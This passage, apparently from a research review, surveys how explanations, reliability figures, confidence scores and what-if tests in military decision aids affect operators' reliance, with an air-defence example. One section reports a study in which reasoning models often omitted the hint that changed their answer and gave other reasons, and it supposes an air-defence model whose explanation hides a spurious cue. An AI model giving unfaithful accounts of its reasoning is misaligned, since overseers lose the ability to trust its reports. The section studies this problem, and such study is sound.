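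Traces became well known through MYCIN, an expert system that Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s. It had several hundred rules for identifying bacterial infections and recommending antibiotics. When the program prompted the doctor for a fact, such as a laboratory result, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that required it. Typing "WHY" again showed the rule that required the first rule's conclusion. After the program reached a conclusion, the doctor could type "HOW" to see the rules behind it. The same technique can explain why the air-defence aid did not choose another label. For example, it did not label the contact "civil" because rule 4 requires the profile "airline traffic", which rule 1 gives only inside an airway.

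A trace does not explain why anyone should believe the rules it lists. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, described this gap in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but the program did not contain the reason, which is that the drug discolours developing teeth. A doctor needs to know that reason to judge whether to break the rule when a child's life is in danger.

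William Swartout's XPLAIN, also published in 1983, was designed to fill that gap. It dealt with digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. Swartout wrote down medical facts and general principles of treatment, and an automatic programmer derived the advisory program from them, recording each step. When a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could use that record to explain that high calcium, like digitalis, can disturb the heart's rhythm.

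A justification of rule 3 might be that attackers tend to switch off their transponders, and that the threshold is 300 knots because civil aircraft in much of the world must stay below 250 knots when they are under 10,000 feet. An officer who reads this may notice that the speed limit applies only at low altitude, while rule 3 doesn't take altitude into account. An airliner that has just begun its descent from 35,000 feet can easily be flying at 380 knots, so its speed is no evidence of an attack. The trace doesn't show this fault in the rule, because every step in it is correct.

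Clancey also found that MYCIN's strategy was hidden in its rules. The order of the conditions in a rule determined which questions came first, but nothing in the program recorded why that order made sense. His later system, NEOMYCIN, stored the diagnostic strategy separately so that the system could explain it. The five-rule aid could explain its strategy by stating that it first sorts contacts by flight profile and then tests only the label that goes with that profile. An officer reading only the rules could easily miss that a descending contact outside the airways can be labelled "hostile" or "unknown" but never "civil", even if its transponder gives a perfect civil reply.

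An evidence display shows the evidence without tracing the system's rules. Suppose the ship also has a weather report and a chart, which show a thunderstorm over the nearest airway and a civil airport ahead of the contact.

| Assessment | Evidence for | Evidence against | What the officer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Outside the airway, descending, fast, no reply | Storm over the airway, airport ahead | The pilot switched off the transponder, and the storm and airport are coincidences |
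| Airliner | Storm over the airway, airport ahead | No reply, outside the airway | The transponder has failed, and the crew left the airway to avoid the storm |

The display is limited by the data behind it. An aid with only the data used by the five rules would have nothing to list under "evidence against" for the hostile label, and an officer could wrongly conclude from the empty box that no such evidence exists. Listing what the aid did not consider, such as weather and flight plans, would be safer.

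Counting the items can mislead her too. An aircraft with a serious electrical or engine failure might lose its transponder, leave its airway and descend, all for one reason. The display would then show three signs of an attack, which together would be little stronger evidence than one.

The four kinds of explanation also take different amounts of time to use. An officer with 100 seconds can read a two-line trace but can't work through the reasons for each rule, so she should study those reasons before the watch.

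### Evidence for competing assessments on a warship

The US Navy's TADMUS prototype had an evidence display of this kind, which also listed the assumptions behind the system's assessment. Liebhaber and Feher found that experienced officers sometimes explain away a cue that does not fit their first guess. The list is useful because it shows them what they must assume to do this. An officer who reads that she must assume a broken transponder, a storm diversion and a misheard radio call may decide that she is assuming too much.

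The Navy's test with eight expert teams could not separate the effect of the evidence list from that of the rest of the display. To do so, testers would have to give crews the same display with and without the list. They would also need scenarios in which the first impression of a contact is wrong, because the list is meant to help in those cases.

### Explanations that make advice more acceptable

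Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared traces, justifications and accounts of strategy. Twenty practising auditors evaluated conclusions from a simulated auditing expert system. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justifications changed their beliefs the most.

This is plausible for experts, because an auditor can compare a justification with what she already knows about accounts, whereas a trace mostly repeats the facts of the case. A naval officer is in a similar position, since she knows a great deal about aircraft but little about the aid's software. But the experiment measured only acceptance, so it does not show whether the auditors would have spotted a wrong conclusion or whether a good justification would have led them to accept it.

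Oduor examined what happens when people see the rule behind each suggestion. Her participants, 90 psychology students, played the mayor of a simulated San Francisco and tried to improve the population's health by building hospitals, housing and other facilities. The aid that made the suggestions was in effect a small rule base of 18 policies, each pairing a problem in the city with an action to correct it. One third of the students saw only the suggested action. Another third also saw a written description of the problem that prompted it, and the rest saw a diagram of how the relevant properties of the city affected one another. In each group, half the students had an aid with a 75% chance of drawing a good suggestion, and the other half had one with a 25% chance.

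The students rated their trust on Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire after a practice session, in which every suggestion was good, and again after ten minutes with the imperfect aid. Trust generally fell. Showing the algorithm significantly affected only two of the five components of trust, perceived understandability and personal attachment. Perceived understandability fell by 0.49 points on a five-point scale for students who saw no algorithm, by 0.40 for those who saw it as a diagram and by 0.05 for those who saw it as text. Personal attachment fell least with the diagram. Because the algorithm had no significant effect on perceived reliability, technical competence or faith, Oduor's summary that presenting it had a direct impact on trust is too strong.

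It is less clear whether the diagram helped students follow the right suggestions. Students with the diagram took an average of 8.8 actions that matched a suggestion when the aid was good and 5.9 when it was poor, while the other two groups showed no significant difference between the two aids. The diagram may have helped students see which aid was worth following. But the software could not distinguish students who followed a suggestion from those who had the same idea independently, and the analysis appears to have treated repeated sessions by one student as sessions by different students. The result needs to be replicated before designers rely on it.

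When Oduor asked the students who had seen the algorithm how to improve it, a fifth of their answers were requests for better explanations of the suggestions. This suggests that these students had seen a rule without learning why it was a good one, which is the same complaint Clancey made about MYCIN.

### How much reasoning to show

Two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory directly measured whether people accepted wrong advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues asked participants to supervise a convoy of one crewed and two robotic vehicles in a simulated city. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested a new route whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as fog or heavy traffic. Participants accepted or rejected each suggestion while watching camera feeds for enemies and answering questions from headquarters.

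Each experiment had 60 participants, mostly students at the University of Central Florida. Over three missions, each person received 18 recommendations, 12 right and 6 wrong. Participants could detect the wrong ones because messages from headquarters reported whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared. One group of 20 saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the agent's reason for it, and a third also saw the reason and how many hours old the underlying report was.

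In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the suggested alternative, and the reasons were longer and included the weight the agent gave each hazard. The table gives the averages per person.

| What the agent showed | Experiment 1: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Experiment 1: right advice rejected (of 12) | Experiment 1: correct decisions (of 18) | Experiment 2: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Experiment 2: correct decisions (of 18) |
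|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 13.2 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 0.90 | 13.3 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 1.50 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, giving reasons reduced over-reliance, with participants accepting 19% of the wrong suggestions instead of 54%. They rejected only slightly more of the right suggestions (9% instead of 7%, not a significant difference), so the improvement did not come from distrusting everything. Six of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions had seen no reasons. Giving reasons did not measurably increase workload or distract participants from looking for enemies.

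The agent's reason probably helped by making its advice easier to check. If the agent gave fog as its reason and headquarters had just reported that the fog had cleared, the participant could see the mistake at once. Without a reason, she had to work out which hazard the advice was meant to avoid.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest that this information was ambiguous and began to overwhelm participants, who then fell back on accepting the agent's suggestions. A report's age is ambiguous because it's hard to know whether to discount a four-hour-old report, and by how much. The evidence that participants were overwhelmed is weaker. Those who saw the age of the report did not rate their workload higher than those who saw only the reason, and they rated time pressure and frustration lower. They may instead have taken the extra detail as a sign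 that the agent had already allowed for the report's age.

The version that gave reasons alone led people to accept the fewest errors, but they trusted it least and rated it least usable, so trust ratings would have been a misleading basis for choosing a design. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust was 58.6 with no reasons, 54.4 with reasons alone and 61.6 with reasons and the age of the report. The difference between the last two was significant. The lower trust in the version with reasons alone was reasonable, given that the agent was wrong a third of the time.

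In the second experiment, reasons had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. Even people who saw no reasons accepted only 1.00 of the six wrong suggestions, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. With more hazards to consider, people followed the agent less often, whether it was right or wrong. The scores for correct decisions imply that they rejected between three and four of the 12 right suggestions, whereas participants in the first experiment rejected about one. These scores don't support the conclusion that more information about the situation has the same effect as an explanation.

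Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18. Participants in the second experiment made a little over 13, after spending longer on each decision, and the best group in the first experiment made nearly 16. The comparison between experiments is rough because different people took part and the second task was harder, but it still shows why a designer should not judge an explanation by over-reliance alone.

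Conditions in the laboratory were also less demanding than on a warship. After a participant acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until she decided, so an approaching threat never cut her reading short. The stakes were low enough that five people across the two experiments fell asleep and were excluded.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

More recent experiments, mostly with learned models and online volunteers, often find that explanations increase over-reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation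 contradicted itself.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversation in which people could question an AI system about its advice. People who used the conversation understood the system better and trusted it more. Both groups over-relied on the system, and using a language model to hold the conversation made this worse. The researchers attribute this to people feeling that they understood the system more deeply than they did.

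These findings seem to conflict with the first RoboLeader experiment. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a way to reconcile them by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. In five studies with 731 participants, a simulated AI helped people solve mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. When following an explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended to skip it.

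On this account, RoboLeader's short reason worked because participants could compare it with a message they already had. Readers can't check a language model's fluent paragraph this way unless it comes with a source, and checking the source takes time. For the five-rule aid, "hostile: no transponder reply" is useful if the officer can see the reply history or call the aircraft on the radio. If the explanation cites a match with an emissions library that she can't open, she has to trust the aid for the explanation as well as the advice.

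Presenting both sides also seems to help, although the evidence comes from a very different task. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true. People who read a language model's explanation over-relied on it when it was wrong. Those who read arguments both for and against the claim did so less, but they did no better than people who used a search engine. This gives some support to the TADMUS designers' idea of showing opposing evidence. It also suggests that good access to the raw data may help as much as a well-written argument.

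### Telling operators why the aid might err

An explanation can also cover an aid's general weaknesses. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students at Cameron University slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base. The students had advice from an automated aid as they decided whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. They expected the aid to perform well, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the experimenters had told them why it might err, for example because shadows can look like a human figure. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more.

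This helped when the aid was reliable, because students would otherwise have rejected good advice. But the reason raised trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. It seems to have worked partly as an excuse, since a mistake is easier to forgive, and looks less like a sign that the aid is broken, when people understand its cause. They still don't know how often the mistake happens.

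In the airfield example, if an instructor tells an officer only that the aid sometimes mislabels airliners because hills block their transponder replies, she may forgive the errors and go on accepting the labels. She also needs to know that the errors happen on the approach to one airfield, so that she can recognise the next case. To decide whether to spend time checking it, she needs to know how often the "hostile" labels there are wrong.

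### Whether the explanation describes the real inference

All this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the system reached its answer. A rule trace is almost guaranteed to be faithful because the engine has to match the conditions of rule 3 to fire it, and the trace is a log of those matches. An officer can test the trace by changing a fact. If she lowers the contact's speed from 380 to 290 knots, rule 3 no longer fires and the label changes to "unknown", as the trace implies.

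A justification in a rule base is less certain to match the rule it explains, because it is usually text that a person wrote. If an engineer later raises the threshold in rule 3 and forgets to update the text, the aid will display the reason for the old threshold. Swartout's method avoided this by deriving the program and its justifications from the same source.

Learned models have no list of rules to log. C2COE (2025), the NATO-accredited centre for research on command and control, writes that such models can become so complex that "their creators struggle to explain how decisions are made". Engineers therefore use a separate process to produce the explanation. In one common method, they make many slight changes to the facts of a case, record how the model's output changes and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the model near that case but may misrepresent it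 for other cases. Another method is to have a language model write out its reasons, but these may not match the computation that produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model can give a plausible account of a decision that leaves out what decided it. They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had changed. Newer models may do better or worse.

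In air defence, a generated explanation could hide a serious fault in the model. Suppose a navy trains a model on recorded exercises in which every mock attack happened at night. The model may learn to treat darkness as a sign of attack. When it labels a night flight hostile, the explanation could cite the aircraft's descent and missing transponder reply without mentioning darkness. Both details would be true and sound sensible, so the officer would have no reason to suspect the model until it labelled an attack at noon civil. In a rule-based system, a rule that used the time of day would appear in the trace the first time it fired.

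Testers can look for such faults by changing the facts an explanation cites. If the model still labels a contact "hostile" after testers give it a civil transponder reply and make it climb, the original facts were not necessary for that label. The test isn't conclusive, because the cited facts may be one of several sets that would each produce the label. Nobody can run it on every contact during a watch, so it is most useful before the system goes to sea.

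A faithful trace can still accompany a wrong label, as it does for the airliner that avoids a storm. The trace shows the officer which facts produced the label, so she can look for any that are false or missing. This benefit could be lost if a navy used a language model to put the trace into ordinary English, because the paraphrase could drop a condition or add a reason that no rule contains. Keeping the original rules and facts one click away would let an officer check the paraphrase when she has time, and let investigators check it afterwards.

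## Prediction facilities that show reliability and likely outcomes

A rule trace shows an officer why the aid labelled a contact hostile, but not how often such labels are wrong or where the aircraft will be in four minutes. Designers have built or proposed four predictive functions, and each predicts something different.

| Function | Question it answers | Example for one "hostile" label |
|---|---|---|
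| General reliability figure | How often is the aid right? | The aid has been right about 94% of contacts |
| Confidence in the present case | How likely is the aid to be right this time? | On this approach, 40% of "hostile" labels have been right |
| Projection | What will happen if nothing changes? | The contact will be 25 nautical miles closer in four minutes |
| What-if test | What would happen if this were different? | With a civil transponder reply, the label would be "unknown" |

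Both percentages come from the airfield example, where an officer who sees only the 94% will accept labels she should check. Many experiments add several functions to a display at once, so it is often hard to tell which ones helped.

### Why a single reliability figure misleads

Soldiers on foot also have to tell friends from enemies. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report on a Canadian defence research project, describes a device on the soldier's gun that sends out a laser query, which a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet decodes and answers. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

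Suppose that 90% of friendly soldiers answer, that enemies never do, and that there are no civilians nearby. The chance that a silent contact is an enemy is then:

P(enemy | silence) = P(enemy) / [P(enemy) + 0.1 × P(friend)]

If half of all contacts are friendly, the probability that a silent contact is an enemy is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91. If 90% are friendly, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 0.53. In a group of 90 friends and 10 enemies, all 10 enemies and 9 of the friends stay silent, so a soldier who shot at every silent contact would be shooting at a friend nearly half the time.

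The device works equally well in both places, and its overall accuracy hardly changes. A soldier who treats every silent contact as an enemy identifies about 95 contacts in 100 correctly when half are friendly, and about 91 in 100 when 90% are. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the device as "over 90% reliable" in both places. But the share of silent contacts who are friends rises from 9% to 47%.

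Civilians make silence even less informative. Among 60 friends, 30 civilians and 10 enemies, 46 people stay silent, and only 10 of them (22%) are enemies. The 90% response rate is also an average, so if one platoon has a bad batch of batteries, most of its members may be silent at the same time.

To interpret silence, a soldier needs some idea of who is in the area, much of which comes from briefings. Bryant summarises an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts, and they mistook friends or neutrals for enemies marginally more often. A briefing that exaggerates the threat could lead soldiers to treat silence as stronger evidence of an enemy than it is.

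### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues set out a framework of three kinds of influence on how soldiers use such devices. Cognitive processes include using the aid's answer as a shortcut instead of weighing the evidence. Social processes include trust, which depends on how reliable the soldier thinks the aid is compared with her own judgement. Motivational processes affect her effort, since people may try less hard when they share a task with a partner, including a machine.

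Disclosing an aid's reliability figure mainly affects the social part. It can correct a soldier's estimate of the aid, but it can't correct her overestimate of her own eyesight, and it gives her no extra reason to look twice when she is tired.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested the effect of disclosing a simulated system's reliability to its users. They measured reliance using signal detection theory, with shooting an enemy as a hit and shooting a friend as a false alarm. They calculated the best possible bias toward or against shooting and compared it with each participant's actual bias.

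The best bias depends on what silence means in that setting and on how bad each mistake is. A soldier should shoot at a silent contact only if what she sees is enough times more common among enemies than among friends. The required ratio is:

β = [P(friend | silence) / P(enemy | silence)] × (harm of shooting a friend / harm of sparing an enemy)

Suppose shooting a friend is ten times worse than sparing an enemy. With the same device as before, β is 1 when half of contacts are friendly and 9 when 90% are. If a silent contact carries equipment that is four times as common among enemies, the soldier should shoot in the first setting and hold fire in the second. If she does the same thing in both settings, she is relying on silence too much in one or too little in the other.

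According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves. Those who believed it was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But the correlation between belief and reliance was not high, which the researchers took as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust. The result fits that explanation, because if each link had a correlation of 0.5, belief and reliance would correlate at only 0.25. Noise in participants' estimates could also explain the result.

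Telling participants the system's true reliability led them to trust and rely on it appropriately. This is good evidence, from a task close to a real military one, that a reliability figure can help. However, researchers must fix the proportion of enemies in advance to use the measure, while a soldier on patrol may find a different mix of people in every village. A field display would be safer if it gave separate figures for a reply and for silence, and updated the figure for silence as estimates of the local mix changed.

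Two further experiments in the Canadian project examined the device's design. In one, the way soldiers activated the aid and the form of its feedback changed their trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. The other compared ways of showing reliability. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better when a graphic dimmed and degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the identification with its reliability than when the two were separate, probably because a soldier watching a contact has little time to look in two places.

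### Confidence in the present case

John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested the effect of showing pilots a decision aid's confidence in each case in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and help them respond. All the pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw its continuously updated confidence.

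The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which matters because the right response to ice on the wing can be wrong for ice on the tail. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better.

This is stronger evidence than a trust questionnaire because the participants were experienced and the researchers counted stalls. However, it may overstate the benefit for air defence. When the aid's confidence drops, a pilot can soon feel whether the aircraft is responding, but an officer who doubts a "hostile" label may have to wait for a radio reply and never get one.

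A classifier such as McGuirl and Sarter's can produce a confidence score along with its answer, but a rule base needs another source for the score. MYCIN's designers had medical experts give each rule a "certainty factor" to record how strongly they believed it. A ship's decision aid could instead show how often it had been right about similar contacts.

Deciding which contacts count as similar is difficult. The group of all "hostile" labels is large, but it mixes labels from around the airfield with labels from open sea. The 20 labels on the shared approach are more relevant, but with 8 of them right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Restricting the group further, to descents in bad weather, might leave two or three cases. A contact unlike any before it has no record, and the display should show this instead of the general average.

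Engineers call an aid's confidence scores well calibrated if the aid is right in about 80% of the cases it marks as 80%, and likewise for other values. Calibration in this sense describes the scores, not the operator's trust. Well-calibrated scores can still be useless. For example, an aid that is right 94% of the time and marks every contact as 94% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the officer choose which contacts to check.

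### Status, reasoning and projection

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) organises this kind of information into three levels. Its model, SAT, adapts a theory of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it and project what will happen next. An agent here is a robot or program that plans and acts with some independence.

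1. Level 1 shows the agent's status, goals and proposed actions.
2. Level 2 shows its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
3. Level 3 shows its projection of the future, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and any uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, rather than all three levels. An officer whose aid recommends warning an approaching aircraft would then see the recommendation and how close the aircraft would be before it could respond. But she would not see the aid's reasons, which would give her the best chance of noticing if it had ignored a thunderstorm.

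The goal of the model is appropriate use. Chen and colleagues expect operators to accept more of an agent's correct suggestions and override more of its wrong ones. They say that trust need not rise, and that it should fall if more information reveals that an agent is unreliable. They also list an outcome that simpler counts omit, in which the operator rejects a wrong suggestion but replaces it with another wrong one.

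Level 3 combines two of the functions in the opening table, a projection of what will happen and a confidence score for how likely the agent is to be right. If an experiment adds all of level 3 at once and performance improves, either function could be the cause.

#### Watching a robot vehicle

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, added the three levels one at a time. Forty-five college students watched a display of a small unmanned vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers in a simulation. One group of 15 saw icons for the state of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. Another also saw zones on the map that could help or harm the vehicle, such as difficult terrain or areas of enemy shelling. The last group saw all of this plus the expected state of the four resources at the end of the route, and the opacity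 of each zone showed how certain it was.

The students answered questions about the vehicle and rated their trust before and after the task on an 11-statement version of Jian's scale. The table gives the averages. The question scores cover the four questions that Boyce and colleagues used to compare all three groups.

| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Questions correct | Workload (0–100) | Usability (0–100) |
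|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 | 78% | 38.1 | 66.5 |
| Status and reasoning | 57.2 | 60.7 | 78% | 37.2 | 78.4 |
| Status, reasoning and projection | 61.5 | 60.1 | 76% | 41.4 | 70.4 |

Trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasoning. The change in trust differed significantly across the three groups (p = .045), but no pairwise comparison was significant. The groups' trust scores also differed by almost seven points before they had used the displays. Workload and usability did not differ significantly.

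The students who saw projections seem to have ignored them. When the researchers asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 named the current status icons, and nobody named the projected status or the uncertainty of the zones. Only 3 named the zones themselves, compared with 11 in the group without projections, so the extra information may have drawn attention away from something useful.

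The task gave students little reason to look ahead, so this result doesn't show that projection is useless. Seven of the eight questions in the full set were about the present or the past, such as which resource had last dropped. The other was about which resource was of least concern for the vehicle. The students also had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment could not measure reliance. Boyce and colleagues say their results are better treated as a pilot study because each group had so few people.

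#### Choosing between plans

The IMPACT project (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, where UxV means any type of unmanned vehicle), which Chen and colleagues use as a design example, involved a task closer to a command decision. Joseph Mercado and colleagues reported the first experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016).

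Thirty participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of the three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants could therefore recognise the errors by comparing the plan with what they knew.

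As the display showed more information, participants got better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. They also trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, and their workload and response times did not increase. In a second experiment in the project, Kimberly Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from projection, and decisions again improved with greater transparency.

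The improvement in rejecting bad plans is the most useful result because it shows that participants did not simply agree more often. The rise in trust is harder to interpret. The agent's preferred plan was right in five missions out of eight at every level, so its accuracy gave participants no reason to trust it more. They may have trusted it more because they could now see when to overrule it, which would be sensible, but they may also have liked a display with more information. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the explanation that best kept people from following wrong advice also produced the least trust.

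### Whether better or finer uncertainty changes decisions

If inaccurate confidence scores mislead people, correcting the scores should help. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this with American online workers. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They made an initial judgement and could revise it after seeing the model's estimate of whether the borrower would repay. Each person worked through 20 cases and saw the outcome of each.

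Calibrating the model cut the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But neither the trust people reported nor the correlation between their decisions and the model's predictions changed noticeably.

Over 20 cases, chance alone can shift the observed frequency by about nine points, so participants could hardly have noticed that the original forecasts were off by that much. A larger error might have mattered more. Calibration could be valuable to a navy even if no officer notices it, because its effects add up over thousands of contacts.

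Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. The theory holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. The researchers therefore exaggerated the displayed numbers to cancel the effect. Their formula changes a calibrated 80% to about 94%, and 20% to about 13%.

People's decisions followed the predictions more closely with the calibrated and exaggerated numbers in both experiments, but their stated trust still did not change. The closer match may be partly due to wider differences between the displayed numbers, which make it easier to respond differently to each case. Closer agreement with the model does not necessarily mean better decisions.

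Correcting the display by exaggerating its confidence would be dangerous on a warship. If an officer's orders required 90% confidence before she could act on a "hostile" label, the display would show at least 90% for contacts that were hostile only 80% of the time. If she learned that the aid inflated its numbers, she would have good reason to distrust all of them.

Accurate confidence scores may also fail to improve decisions when the operator has no better alternative. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not, on their own, improve the joint decisions of person and model. Results also depended on whether the person knew something that could make up for the model's errors. At the shared airfield, a 40% confidence score is useful because the officer's own check is right 90% of the time.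 If her check were also right only 40% of the time, she would know the system was likely to be wrong but have no more reliable way to decide.

#### One score, or many

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are uncertain. In their study, 192 Americans with degrees but no medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering.

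One group saw no information about uncertainty, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Followed a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |
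| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, and the effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. When the model was wrong, people agreed with it 57% of the time with shading and 52% of the time with no uncertainty shown. The shading reflects the probability the model assigned to each word, which is different from the probability that a claim is true. A model may split the probability between "aircraft" and "plane" when both would be right, or assign a high probability to a false date.

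Showing people a score for each reasoning step made them less confident in their own answers, but they also checked fewer outside sources. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display may have been clear enough for people to judge the reliability of the model's answer without searching. Participants' accuracy did not change, which gives little support to the idea that they judged it well. They seem to have relied on the model's own uncertainty scores instead of independent evidence, even though language models are often overconfident.

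An air-defence display could have the same effect. If an officer sees separate confidence scores for a contact's speed, altitude and transponder reply, she may feel that she has examined the contact when she has only read the aid's scores. Placing each score beside the raw reading would at least show her the evidence.

Another approach is to give operators feedback meant to correct their trust. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that such feedback did not make people use automated advice more accurately or add to the benefits of a more transparent display. Telling an operator that she trusts an aid too much may not help much if she still can't tell which recommendations are wrong.

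### What-if tests

A projection shows one future, assuming present conditions continue. A what-if test lets the operator change something and see how the result changes. She can change a fact about a contact when the aid labels contacts, and can also change her own plan when the aid recommends actions.

The five-rule aid labelled the contact hostile because it was outside every airway, descending at 380 knots and not replying. The officer could change one fact at a time.

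| Change | New label |
|---|---|
| Civil transponder reply | Unknown |
| Speed of 290 knots | Unknown |
| Level flight | Unknown |
| Inside an airway | Unknown |

The "hostile" label depends on all four facts, so it would not hold if any one of them were wrong. If the officer suspects that a ridge is blocking the transponder signal, the first row shows that this would affect the label. The table also shows that the contact would become "civil" only if she changed both its position and its reply.

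These results describe only the aid's rules, so they don't show how dangerous the aircraft is. A pilot who has switched off his transponder to attack the ship is just as dangerous even if a civil reply would change the label. The officer also can't test a fact that the aid doesn't use. For example, she can't ask what would happen without the thunderstorm, because no rule refers to the weather.

Testing a plan is harder, because the aid has to predict how other people will respond. If the officer considers turning the ship away, the aid can calculate the new distance from the aircraft with some accuracy. But the pilot's response to being illuminated with radar depends on whether he is lost, frightened or hostile. A single precise track on the screen could hide the fact that the prediction rests on a guess about his intentions. Showing one track for each plausible intention would make this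 uncertainty visible, though it would take the officer longer to read.

There is very little evidence on whether what-if tests improve reliance in command and control. Chen and colleagues propose a "what if" mode for comparing solutions as a design principle for transparent interfaces, but they report no test of it. In the first IMPACT experiment, participants compared two plans, which is a limited version of the idea. But the agent chose both plans, and the experiment varied how much information participants saw about them, not whether participants could change the plans.

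No published experiment appears to have given military operators the same aid with and without a what-if function and counted how much right and wrong advice they accept. Such an experiment would need a time limit, because an officer with 100 seconds before a missile arrives can try only a few what-if tests if each takes ten seconds, and she may choose ones that confirm what she already believes. The aid could instead automatically find and display the smallest change that would alter its label, so the experiment should include that version too.

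## How workload, anchoring and training change reliance

An officer may know exactly how far to trust a decision aid and still use it badly. If she is busy, she may follow advice she distrusts because she has no time to check it. A poor recommendation may also bias her decision, even when she has time to check it and recognizes that it is poor. Training could help with both problems, but the evidence for this is weaker than a recent study of West Point cadets suggests.

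### Following an aid without trusting it

A heavy workload weakens the link between trust and reliance. Suppose 30 contacts appear within ten minutes and an officer needs a minute to check each one. She can check ten at most, so whatever she thinks of the aid, she must either accept at least 20 of its labels unchecked or leave those contacts unidentified. If only eight contacts appear, she has time to check them all, and how many she checks depends on how much she trusts the aid. Daly's airborne command experiment fits this pattern, since people who had read that the aid was damaged accepted more of its recommendations when they were busy.

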